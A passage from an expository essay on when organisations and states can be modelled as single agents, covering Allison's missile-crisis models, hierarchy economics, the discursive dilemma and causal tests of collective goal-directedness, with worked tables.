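Starting from 0.4, the office's rule gives 0.888, then 0.368, then 0.861, and the series never settles. Someone who predicted that next year would resemble this year would often be badly wrong, even though the office never changed the rule. Organisations can also be more reliable than their parts. The US Navy had several teams work separately on the same component of its Polaris missile. If four teams each have a 40% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

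Bendor and Hammond see little bargaining in Kennedy's meetings. The advisers disagreed, but perhaps only about what would work, and people who share a goal can settle such disagreements by argument. If bargaining had produced a result nobody intended, one would also expect Kennedy to have preferred something other than the blockade, and Bendor and Hammond note that Allison gives no evidence that he did.

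These criticisms of Allison's theory are sound. His explanations are less exact than the term "model" suggests, and he should have used a better version of the single-agent model. But the game still treats the Soviet Union as one player, so it can't explain why officers shot down a plane without orders.

### Is the state literally a person?

Most theorists who write that "Moscow decided" regard it as shorthand, but Alexander Wendt argued in 2004 that states really are persons. He pointed out that people can predict world politics well by attributing beliefs and intentions to states, which would be surprising if nothing real corresponded to these attributions. In his view, a state's intentions depend on its members but can't be reduced to them, since a state could keep the same intentions with different people in office. He also considered whether states are organisms and, much more tentatively,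 whether they are conscious.

Colin Wight replied in the same journal that only people act. A state gives them powers they would not otherwise have. The presidency allowed Kennedy to order a blockade, for example, but he still had to give the order and others had to carry it out. Wight objected that Wendt's theory leaves these people out. The theory may also hide who was responsible, which was Krasner's complaint about the bargaining model.

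Wight is right that every act of a state requires human action, but Wendt does not deny this. The more useful disagreement is about whether the state's aims would stay the same if other people held office. Krasner's claim that another president might have accepted the missiles counts against Wendt in this case, though nobody can test it.

### When chance removes a leader

Assassination attempts come close to such an experiment, because luck often decides whether the leader survives. In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler left. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They focused on the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, and compared countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived. If institutions alone determined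 how states behave, the two groups should have behaved alike afterwards.

A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Democracies showed no comparable change in their institutions. The results for war were weaker. Successful assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was some evidence that they shortened large wars. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of a leader's death from the effect of a narrow escape, since an autocrat who survives may become more repressive.

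Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll (2015) studied foreign policy more directly, through votes at the United Nations. They found that a state's voting tended to shift when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous one, mainly in non-democracies. On the test of persistence, the single-agent description therefore seems to fit democracies better than autocracies. However, some of the continuity in democracies may come only from successive leaders facing the same voters.

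## How hierarchies compute: economic models, 1967 to 2000

Bendor and Hammond complained that Allison's models were too loose to test. Economists had been writing more exact models of organisations since 1967. In most of these, everyone is trying to do what the organisation's head wants, so the delegation problem does not arise. Even then, the organisation can garble its orders, approve bad projects or decide too late.

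### Control loss

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had eighteen people draw an owl in turn, each copying the previous person's drawing. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that large firms face the same danger, because orders pass down through several managers and reports come back up through them. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If each handover preserves a fraction α, then in a firm with n levels

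control = αⁿ⁻¹

A hierarchy with seven levels has six handovers. If each preserves 90% of the intention, about 53% (0.9⁶) reaches the people who do the work, and the rest is control loss.

This can happen even if everyone obeys. When the head of a firm adds a level to the hierarchy, information from the shop floor is retold one more time before it reaches her. Her time is also limited, so to learn about the new parts of the firm she has to give up some detail about the old ones.

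To see what this implies for the size of firms, suppose that every manager supervises s people and earns β times as much as each of them. Workers earn w, and a worker who did exactly what the head intended would produce goods worth v after the cost of materials. The firm's profit is then

profit = v(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ − w(sⁿ − βⁿ) / (s − β)

Williamson leaves out the small term βⁿ. The table uses invented figures. Each manager supervises five people, workers earn $100 a day, each higher level earns 50% more than the one below it, and v = $250.

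| Handovers | Workers | Control | Output per worker | Pay per worker, including managers | Firm's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | $225 | $130 | $475 |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | $203 | $139 | $1,588 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | $182 | $142 | $5,069 |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | $164 | $143 | $13,447 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | $148 | $143 | $15,217 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | $133 | $143 | −$155,713 |

Growth eventually becomes unprofitable because each worker does less of what the head intended as the firm grows. Managers' pay does not limit the firm's size, since the cost of managers per worker hardly rises after the third handover.

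The model gives better evidence that firm size has a limit than of where that limit lies. If each handover preserved 95% instead of 90%, the most profitable firm would have ten handovers and nearly ten million workers. Nobody can measure α accurately enough to choose between these answers. A firm needs fewer levels if each manager supervises more people. A hundred workers need two handovers if every manager supervises ten people, and three if every manager supervises five. If each handover preserves 90% in the flatter firm, the taller firm does better only if its less busy managers preserve more than 93% at each handover.

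Later economists disputed whether losses have to accumulate. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that losses need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller built a model in which effective monitoring lets a firm grow without losing efficiency. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) argues that both are wrong, and replies to Marris and Mueller that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original.

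That is true of a single copy, but a manager can ask for several. McCallum's conductors and station agents reported on the same trains for this reason. Suppose that at each handover three people separately carry a yes-or-no order, each gets it right 90% of the time, and the recipient believes the majority. The order is then correct after one handover 97% of the time and after all six about 84% of the time, but each handover takes three messengers instead of one.

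Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated one superior and one honest subordinate over time. A superior with a poor picture of the situation asks the wrong questions, and the answers make her picture worse. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each. It did not collapse in an earlier version of the simulation, where the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions. They found this unrealistic and made the answers deteriorate faster, citing experiments like Bartlett's. The claim that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable therefore depends heavily on the assumption that answers deteriorate faster than questions.

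If Williamson is broadly right, a leader's goal should predict decisions near the top of an organisation better than actions near the bottom. This fits the missile crisis, in which Khrushchev's aims explain the decision to send the missiles but not the shooting down of the U-2.

### Who may approve a project

A firm also has to choose among proposals, and the people who screen them make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining their judgements. In a hierarchy, a proposal that the first screener accepts goes to a second, who must also accept it. In a "polyarchy", either screener can accept it alone, much as an author rejected by one publisher can try another. If each screener accepts a given type of project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

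Suppose each screener accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The table also includes a committee of three that decides by majority, one of the arrangements that *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz 1988) added to the comparison. The last two columns assume 100 proposals, half of them good, and a loss of $1 million on each bad project.

| Who must accept | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total gain if a good project earns $1 million | Total gain if it earns $2 million |
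|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single screener | 80% | 30% | $25 million | $65 million |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | $27.5 million | $59.5 million |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | $22.5 million | $70.5 million |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | $34 million | $78.8 million |

Requiring both approvals is better than requiring only one when a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, but worse when a good project earns twice what a bad one loses. The committee does better than either rule but needs more assessments. It makes 237 even if the third member looks only at proposals the other two disagree on, compared with 155 when two screeners must both accept.

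An outsider who saw only the results would probably call the firm that requires both approvals cautious and the firm that requires one adventurous, even though both employ equally careful people. The test of prediction could expose this mistake. If the government offered to cover the losses on failed projects, a firm that feared losses would accept more projects, but a firm that merely required both approvals would keep rejecting 91% of the bad ones until someone changed the rule or the screeners changed their standards.

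Sometimes the outsider would be right, because someone chose the rule for its effects. A bank that requires two signatures on large payments wants to avoid bad payments, and might well require a third signature if fraud increased. The goal then predicts changes in the rule, which itself predicts the daily decisions.

Felipe Csaszar (2012) tested this kind of model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds, some run by one manager and others by several. As the model predicts, requiring more agreement among the managers led to fewer purchases, fewer bad purchases and more missed opportunities. But the funds may differ in more than structure, because investors who dislike risk may prefer to decide by consensus.

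The percentages in the table depend on the assumptions that screeners err independently and that they keep the same standards under both rules. If two people with the same training make exactly the same mistakes, the firm accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones whether one or both must accept. Someone who knows that a colleague will check his approvals may reasonably be more lenient, which would narrow the gap between the two structures.

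### A thousand reports

Every additional assessment takes time, and a correct decision can come too late to be useful, as the warnings from Chile's Cyberstride program did. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied this delay by treating managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to carry out a decision after receiving information.

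In the simplest case, N reports arrive together, each containing one number, and the head needs the total. In one step, a clerk can add one number to his running total, either from a new report or from a colleague's subtotal. The shortest possible time with P clerks is

steps = ⌊N / P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and N mod P is the remainder when N is divided by P.

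Suppose four clerks have to total ten reports. In the first two steps, each clerk adds up two reports, which leaves four subtotals and two reports. In the third step, two of the clerks add the leftover reports to their subtotals, while a third adds the fourth clerk's subtotal to his own. Combining the three remaining subtotals takes two more steps, so the total is ready after five, as the formula predicts.

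| Clerks | Steps adding reports | Steps combining subtotals | All steps | Share of paid time spent adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 65% |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 18% |

With a thousand reports, the first nine extra clerks save almost 900 steps, but the last five hundred save none. More clerks can't remove the last steps because each addition joins only two numbers. A clerk's total can cover at most one report after one step, two after two steps, four after three, and 512 after ten. A total that covers all thousand therefore takes at least eleven steps, however many people the firm employs.

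The fastest arrangement also differs from the usual organisation chart. A regular pyramid might have a hundred clerks who each add ten reports, ten supervisors who each add ten subtotals, and a head who adds the last ten. That takes 30 steps and 111 people, compared with 17 steps and 100 people in the table. The pyramid is slower because the supervisors and the head wait while others work. In the faster arrangement, the future head starts by adding ten reports like everyone else. The head then adds a subtotal from a colleague who has only added reports, then one from a colleague who has already combined two subtotals, and so on. The people who report directly to the head have therefore done different amounts of work.

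Idle clerks are less of a problem when new reports keep arriving, because they can start on the next batch when they finish one. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that an organisation may then hire more managers to handle a faster flow of tasks, as well as to finish each task sooner.

The formula applies only to work that people can do in parts and combine in any grouping. This includes adding numbers and finding the cheapest of a thousand suppliers, since the cheapest overall must be the cheapest in its group. Combining the medians of separate groups, however, can give the wrong overall median. If one clerk has the numbers 1, 2 and 9, another has 3, 4 and 5, and a third has 6, 7 and 8, their medians are 2, 4 and 7. The median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. The formula also does not apply to tasks in which each step depends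 on the one before. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could not have split his exchange of letters with Khrushchev among a hundred advisers, because each letter answered the last.

### Specialists and their managers

Radner's clerks handle every kind of report equally fast, and they absorb a colleague's subtotal as quickly as a fresh report. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) changes both assumptions. In its model, people process a type of information faster if they specialise in it, but their colleagues need time to absorb what they pass on.

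Suppose a shop receives customs forms and insurance claims. A clerk who handles both takes 10 minutes per document, and a clerk who specialises in one type takes 6. With two specialists, though, one must also spend an hour a day reading what the other has done. For ten documents a day, one generalist needs 100 minutes and the two specialists need 120 in total. For thirty documents, the generalist needs 300 minutes and the specialists need 240. Specialising saves time once there are more than 15 documents a day.

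Bolton and Dewatripont find that people in an efficient organisation delegate work to subordinates only when overloaded, because every handover takes up someone's reading time. Efficient networks in their model are also centralised. This gives a reason for having a hierarchy even when everyone can be trusted, though the model does not cover how the firm chooses its goal.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained management levels by what people know. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others up to specialists. If a worker solves a share q of the problems he meets, and each question takes a manager a fraction h of the time between a worker's problems, one manager can help

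workers per manager = 1 / (h(1 − q))

If each worker meets one problem an hour and solves 80% of them, and answering a question takes 15 minutes, one manager can help 1 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers. A firm with 400 workers therefore needs 20 managers. If the managers solve three-quarters of the problems they receive, the remaining 20 an hour keep five specialists busy. The firm could instead train all 400 workers to solve the hardest problems, but each would use that knowledge only once every 20 hours.

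The theory predicts different effects from two kinds of technology that people often treat as one. If a better telephone system halves the time a question takes, each manager can help 40 workers instead of 20. Alternatively, the firm can keep 20 workers per manager and hire workers who solve only 60% of problems. Faster communication may therefore leave workers knowing less and relying more on their superiors. Software that helps workers find answers themselves should have the opposite effect.

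Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) examined this distinction with data on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers with planning software and workers with computer-aided design had more autonomy, but both groups had less in firms with internal data networks. A theory that computers only centralise or only decentralise firms would not predict both results, so they are a good test of the distinction. Still, firms that already wanted more central control may have been quicker to install networks.

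The number of management levels is harder to interpret. In a sample of more than 300 large American firms, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 7.2 in 1999. Cheaper communication could explain this, but so could competition. Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf (2010) found that firms removed more levels in industries where the 1989 free-trade agreement between the United States and Canada exposed them to more competition.

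American law offices also behave roughly as Garicano's theory suggests. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* used confidential 1992 census records on thousands of these offices and found that lawyers work in hierarchies more often in larger markets, where they can also specialise more narrowly. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated that working in hierarchies raises lawyers' output by at least 30%. They inferred this figure from lawyers' earnings using a model of knowledge hierarchies, so it is only as reliable as the model. For example, if partners earn more partly because they bring in clients, some of the apparent return to their legal knowledge is actually a return to bringing in clients.

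### Conflicting interests

In Garicano's model, workers refer a problem to their manager only when they can't solve it. But a worker who prefers not to try can also refer it, and his manager may not know the difference. If workers could solve 80% of their problems but referred 40% instead of 20%, each manager could help only 10 workers instead of 20. An outsider would conclude that the workers were badly trained, and the firm might waste money training them.

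Williamson's α combines misunderstanding and disobedience in a single number. This makes his formula widely applicable, but a firm that knows its α still can't tell whether to write clearer orders or change how it pays people. In Radner's model, extra clerks help only if the reports they process are true. More staff at Gosplan could have added up the factories' figures sooner, but the factories would still have hidden their capacity.

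Sah and Stiglitz's comparison also changes if one of two screeners takes bribes to accept every bad project. When both must accept, the share of bad projects accepted rises from 9% to 30%, because the honest screener still rejects the rest. When either can accept a project alone, the share rises from 51% to 100%. A firm that distrusts its staff therefore has a reason to require two approvals, even if that means rejecting some good projects.

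## When a group counts as one agent: voting paradoxes and causal tests since 1979

The economic models of hierarchies start from the goal of the organisation's head and calculate how much of it survives. Philosophers have asked whether an organisation can have views or goals that none of its members has, not even its head. The modern debate owes much to "The Corporation as a Moral Person", a 1979 article by the American philosopher Peter French.

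### French's decision structure

French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is the organisation chart, which shows who answers to whom and who may decide what. The other is the rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's own, which are usually part of its policies.

In French's example, three executives of Gulf Oil vote on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. They have reports from lower levels of the company, and the private motives of the people who wrote them have been diluted as the reports moved up. Suppose the executives vote to join, one of them because he hopes for a promotion. French would say that if the right people followed the right procedure and the decision fits company policy, Gulf Oil joined for its own reasons, whatever the executives' personal motives were.

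This resembles Hobbes's rule that a representative's act belongs to the company only if it stays within the limits set by the sovereign's letter, except that French's corporation sets many of those limits itself. It has a similar weakness, because if Gulf's written policy is to obey the law and the cartel is illegal, then by the written rules Gulf never joined it. French can reply that the real policy is the one the company follows in practice, but an observer then has to infer that policy from the company's behaviour, and French's theory includes no method for doing so. The philosopher John Danley rejected the whole approach in 1980, holding that corporations cannot intend anything and that the individuals in them are responsible for what they do.

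French was mainly interested in blame, and his theory attributes a decision to the corporation after someone has made it. Knowing how the three executives were going to vote would be enough to predict the vote at Gulf. A stronger case for treating the corporation as an agent needs an example in which predicting the group's opinion on a question from every member's opinion on it gives the wrong answer.

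### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three directors of a water company have to settle three questions about an old dam. They vote on each one separately, and the majority decides.

| Director | Is the dam unsafe? (p) | If it is unsafe, should we drain the reservoir? (if p then q) | Should we drain the reservoir? (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
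| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the directors contradicts himself. Brown thinks the dam is unsafe but would rather repair it without draining the reservoir. Clark would drain the reservoir if the dam were unsafe, but he thinks it is safe. The board, however, has declared that the dam is unsafe, that the reservoir must be drained if the dam is unsafe, and that it will not drain the reservoir.

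In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described how this problem arises in courts where several judges decide a case together. One majority may find that the contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant broke it, while most of the judges think he owes nothing. The philosopher Philip Pettit later treated this as a problem for any group that has to reason collectively, and called it the discursive dilemma.

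Such contradictions need not be common. Each director can hold one of four consistent combinations of views on p and q, so there are 64 possible combinations for three directors. If all 64 are equally likely, the majority contradicts itself in six of them, or about 9%. In practice, directors also talk to one another before they vote, which may bring their views closer together.

### The impossibility theorem

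List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once when the questions are connected in this way, so a better rule cannot solve the problem without giving up at least one condition.

- Universal domain. The rule has to work for every combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- Anonymity. All votes count equally, so the result stays the same if two members exchange their views.
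- Systematicity. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
- Collective rationality. The group answers every question, does not contradict itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

The dam example shows why. Two directors accept that the dam is unsafe, two accept that if it is unsafe the company should drain the reservoir, and two accept that the company should not drain it. By anonymity, it makes no difference which two directors support each statement. By systematicity, the board has to treat the three statements alike, because each has two supporters. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to accept that the dam is safe, that the company should drain the reservoir and that the conditional is false. This is also a contradiction, because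 logicians count a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part false, which here would mean that the dam is unsafe and the company should not drain the reservoir. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule, and one can construct a similar case for any group of two or more.

A single yes-or-no question doesn't cause this problem, which comes from the logical links between questions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that satisfies a set of attractive conditions, as List and Pettit recall in *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*. They compare their own theorem with Kenneth Arrow's result that no procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a few reasonable requirements.

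A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the conditions. It can drop anonymity and let the chairman decide everything, but then the company's views are just the chairman's. It can also leave some questions unanswered. If the board accepts a statement only when all the directors agree, it has no view about the dam and can't tell its engineers what to do.

A group may also stay consistent because of who its members happen to be. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting stays consistent if the members can form a line in which, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side and all those who say no stand on the other. The three directors cannot form such a line, because each is alone in his opinion on one question and all three would have to stand at one of its two ends. When an odd number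 of members can form such a line, the majority agrees with the middle person on every question. An observer who knows that person's opinions then does not need to ascribe any to the group.

Giving up systematicity, by contrast, can leave the group with views that do not match those of any member. The board could vote on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third from the results. It would then decide to drain the reservoir, although two of its three directors oppose doing so.

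### Views that the members reject

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit regard a group as an agent if it forms beliefs about its surroundings, has aims, and acts on those beliefs to achieve the aims. A group that contradicts itself can't do this reliably. They conclude that a group agent must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, to keep its judgements consistent.

In the extreme case, every member rejects the group's view. Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant earns enough, the house is worth the price and the paperwork is in order. Three loan officers each doubt a different one of these conditions. Each condition has two votes for it, so if the bank follows the majority on each, it grants a loan that all three officers would refuse.

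Such cases can also develop gradually. The water company's board might declare the dam unsafe in January and then, in March, adopt a policy of draining unsafe reservoirs. If someone asks in June whether to drain this one, the board is already committed to doing so. But if that question had come up first, in January, the directors would have voted against draining. After then agreeing that the dam was unsafe, they could not consistently have adopted the policy. The order of business can therefore change the board's official positions even when its three members keep the same opinions throughout.

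The single-agent description improves prediction here. In a Hobbesian assembly, a list of the members' opinions is enough to predict a single vote, but it can fail for a series of connected votes. If the board stands by its record, someone who has read only the minutes and assumes that the company will act consistently with them will predict the right result, while someone who asks each director in June whether he wants to drain the reservoir will not.

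### An individualist reply

An individualist can accept all of this and still deny that the company holds any view, because the result follows from how the directors voted, the procedure they adopted and the minutes they keep, all of which belong in a good model of the members. List and Pettit agree that a group's judgements depend entirely on its members, and claim only that one can't infer the group's answer to a question from the members' answers to that same question. On the individualist's account, a survey of the directors in June fails because it includes too few questions.

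He can add that directors can anticipate later votes. Brown knows in January that he doesn't want to drain the reservoir. If he expects the policy to pass in March, he can vote that the dam is safe, although he believes the opposite. The board then finds the dam safe by two votes to one, and nothing commits it to draining the reservoir. Even if Brown votes honestly, he and Clark can reopen the January decision in June. A board stays consistent only if enough members want it to or if an outside body, such as a court or regulator, holds it to its earlier decisions.

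This reply seems right about what produces the decision. It is less convincing as advice to an outsider, who can often find a company's published commitments but rarely knows which directors regret them. Which description is better depends on how often boards honour inconvenient commitments, and neither side's arguments settle that.

The dilemma also applies only to bodies that vote on connected questions, such as boards, courts and cabinets. Most employees of a large company never vote on anything, so the argument may support treating the board as an agent without supporting the same for the company. A group can also have consistent opinions without having a goal. To find out whether it has one, an observer has to look at what the group does when its circumstances change.

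### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of how goal-directed a system is, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It applies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The assumption has to allow for mistakes, since otherwise a single bad choice would refute it. The observer therefore considers a range of imaginary agents that all want the same thing but differ in how reliably they choose the better option. A number β describes this reliability. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large it always chooses what suits its goal best. Apart from that, each imaginary agent behaves as randomly as possible, so that the observer assumes nothing else about it. For a series of similar choices among n options,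 the score is

goal-directedness = maximum over β of the average of [log Pβ(choice) − log(1/n)]

where Pβ(choice) is the probability that the imaginary agent would have made the choice that the real system made.

In the earlier example, a firm chooses each year between Spain and Poland. We assume here that each country is cheaper in half of the years and that the saving is always the same. The table gives the firm's score for the goal of low production cost, using natural logarithms.

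| Share of years in the cheaper country | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A firm that stays in Spain regardless of cost is in the cheaper country half the time and correctly scores zero. In the last row, a firm that always picks the more expensive country scores as high as one that always picks the cheaper one. This looks odd, but MacDermott and colleagues accept it because such a record is equally unlikely to be an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two.

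The score is also the same whether the observer measures costs in dollars or euros, and it is zero for anything the system can't affect. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had simulated agents cross a small grid to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agents' score for reaching it fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, a firm's continued solvency in a boom is weak evidence that it was aiming at solvency.

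For firms and states, the score's main drawback is that it compares a goal's predictions with chance. Almost any sensible account of a company will beat chance, including one that describes only its managers. Turning the score into the test of prediction would require replacing log(1/n) with the logarithm of the probability that the best available model of the members gives to each choice. A positive score would then mean that the company's goal predicts its choices better than the model of its members does.

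### One decision-maker in place of many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) compare a detailed model, in which every member makes his own decisions, with a simple model, in which one decision-maker stands for the whole group. They translate each change to the members or their surroundings into a change in the simple model. The group counts as one agent if the two models' predictions match after every such change. Computer scientists call a simple model with this property a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

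The requirement is stricter than a good fit to past behaviour, because two models may give the same account of all past behaviour but different predictions about the effect of raising a tax.

Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part of the program, the critic, forecasts the reward that each action will bring. The other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest forecast. The critic's only goal is an accurate forecast and the actor's is a high one, so neither part has reward itself as its goal. They prove that the two together still behave exactly like a single agent that maximises reward, as long as the critic's forecasts are correct.

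A company could work in the same way. Suppose it pays its forecasters for accuracy and its managers for choosing the project with the best profit forecast. If the forecasters expect $3 million from one project and $5 million from another, the managers choose the second. If a new tax then cuts the second project's profit to $2 million, the forecasters revise their figure and the managers switch to the first. The company would pursue profit even if nobody in it cared about profit. The reverse happened at the airline that set its fares too low, where every department wanted profit but the company fell short of it.

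Another of their examples helps explain how that can happen. Two departments share one goal, and each chooses between an old and a new computer system. The company gains 1 if both use the old system, 2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. A single decision-maker would choose the new system for both. But if both departments now use the old one, neither can raise the company's gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. The single-agent model's prediction is then wrong, even though the departments share a goal. The prediction is right if each department chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

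Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't form an agent of any interesting kind. If every member would keep following the same rule whatever the others did and whatever the results, the group won't respond to changes in its members' behavior or in the results either. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps separate any situations that the members distinguish. Merton's clerks come close to being such a group, since they applied the residence rule to the polar pilot even where it defeated its purpose.

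### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close different groups come. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. The largest has 412 citizens and the smallest 99. A citizen's satisfaction is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is his own country's pollution and Q is the pollution of all five together. The first term is what he gains from production, the second makes further production less and less valuable, and the third is the harm from pollution anywhere. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

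The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each of which has a satisfaction of the same form with its own numbers A, B and D. A country that does as well as it can, given what the others emit, will choose

q = A / (2B) − (D / B) × Q

Suppose there are five identical countries, and the numbers describing their citizens all lie in the middle of the ranges that Jørgensen and colleagues used. Each country then emits 1.67 units of pollution, or 8.33 in total. If a tax in one country reduces what its citizens gain from production by a tenth, its pollution falls to 1.23. The other four each increase theirs to 1.73, because a little more pollution does less harm when there is less of it already. A useful model of the countries has to predict both changes correctly.

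Jørgensen and colleagues changed each citizen's gains from production by a different random amount. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate them into a new A for each country, relative to B. They then tested the result on 500 changes the network had not seen. Their baseline was a forecast that pollution would stay as it was before the change.

They did this for three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, every citizen reports his a, b and d, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total satisfaction. Citizens also make or receive payments that depend on how their reports affect everybody else, so each does best by telling the truth. Under median voting, each citizen names his preferred level, and the country adopts the one in the middle. Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen at random and does what he wants.

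| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are averages over the test cases, summed over the five countries.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the sum of the citizens' satisfactions has the same form as the country's satisfaction, so the country is exactly equivalent to one agent. The result was thus certain in advance, and the remaining error arises only because the network learned the translation imperfectly. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country that follows its median voter still behaves very much like a single agent with stable preferences, even though no such equivalence holds in general.

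Once the lots are drawn, a country under a random dictator is a perfect single agent, because each dictator's satisfaction has the same form as a country's. It fails the causal test because its goal changes with every draw and nobody can forecast it beforehand. In terms of the three tests, it has a goal at any moment but lacks persistence. A country with one permanent dictator would also have persistence and would score extremely well, even though the goal would be his alone. The causal test therefore can't distinguish a state's own goal from its ruler's, and neither could the clay tablets of Uruk.

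The simulation also doesn't show that the single-agent model outperforms a model of the members. The table compares it only with a forecast that nothing will change, which is easy to outperform. It couldn't outperform the model of the citizens, because that model generated the data. The single-agent model's advantage is that it is simpler, since it describes five decision-makers instead of a thousand.

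Even this simplification is smaller than it seems, because the network must specify how the tax affects each of the thousand citizens. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule doesn't require this detail, because only the total matters and an observer could use the average tax. Under median voting, it may matter a good deal whether the tax falls on people near the middle or on people who already wanted very little pollution. A single-agent model is therefore most useful when the observer can ignore who in the group has been affected.

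Jørgensen and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. They assume that everyone's preferences have the same mathematical form and that every country has already adjusted fully to what the others are doing. They also assume that changing what citizens gain from production leaves the country's sensitivity to world pollution unchanged, which they know to be true only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Finally, they assume that countries carry out whatever they decide, without delegation problems, officials who hide information or long delays in delivering orders.

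### Does the modeller put the goal there?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal sometimes has no visible effect on behaviour. A mouse that looks for cheese where there is none moves like a mouse with no interest in cheese. If a black hole at the centre of a grid swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, nobody can tell whether the mouse wanted to reach it. Companies raise the same difficulty, because when a regulator fixes the price of water, a company that aims to charge more behaves like one that doesn't.

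They also think that MacDermott and colleagues' measure breaks down when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. An analyst can resolve this circularity only by assuming something about how the mice reason, and the measured goal then depends on that assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, assume that each country has settled on its best response to the others.

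Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of classifier to tell which task a network had learned from its internal numbers alone. Neither did better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many internal forms that it has no recognisable signature. This is a reason to doubt that a company's organisation chart will reveal its goal. But the classifiers' failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, and companies also leave evidence in plain language, as Tenneco did in its plan for moving production.

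Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measures as useful tools if researchers stated their assumptions openly and used the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. Once researchers have fixed the assumptions, they can no longer control the result. For the random dictators, Jørgensen and colleagues supplied a figure that their model would otherwise have had to estimate, and the model still did worse than the forecast that nothing would change.

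### What a test on a real firm would need

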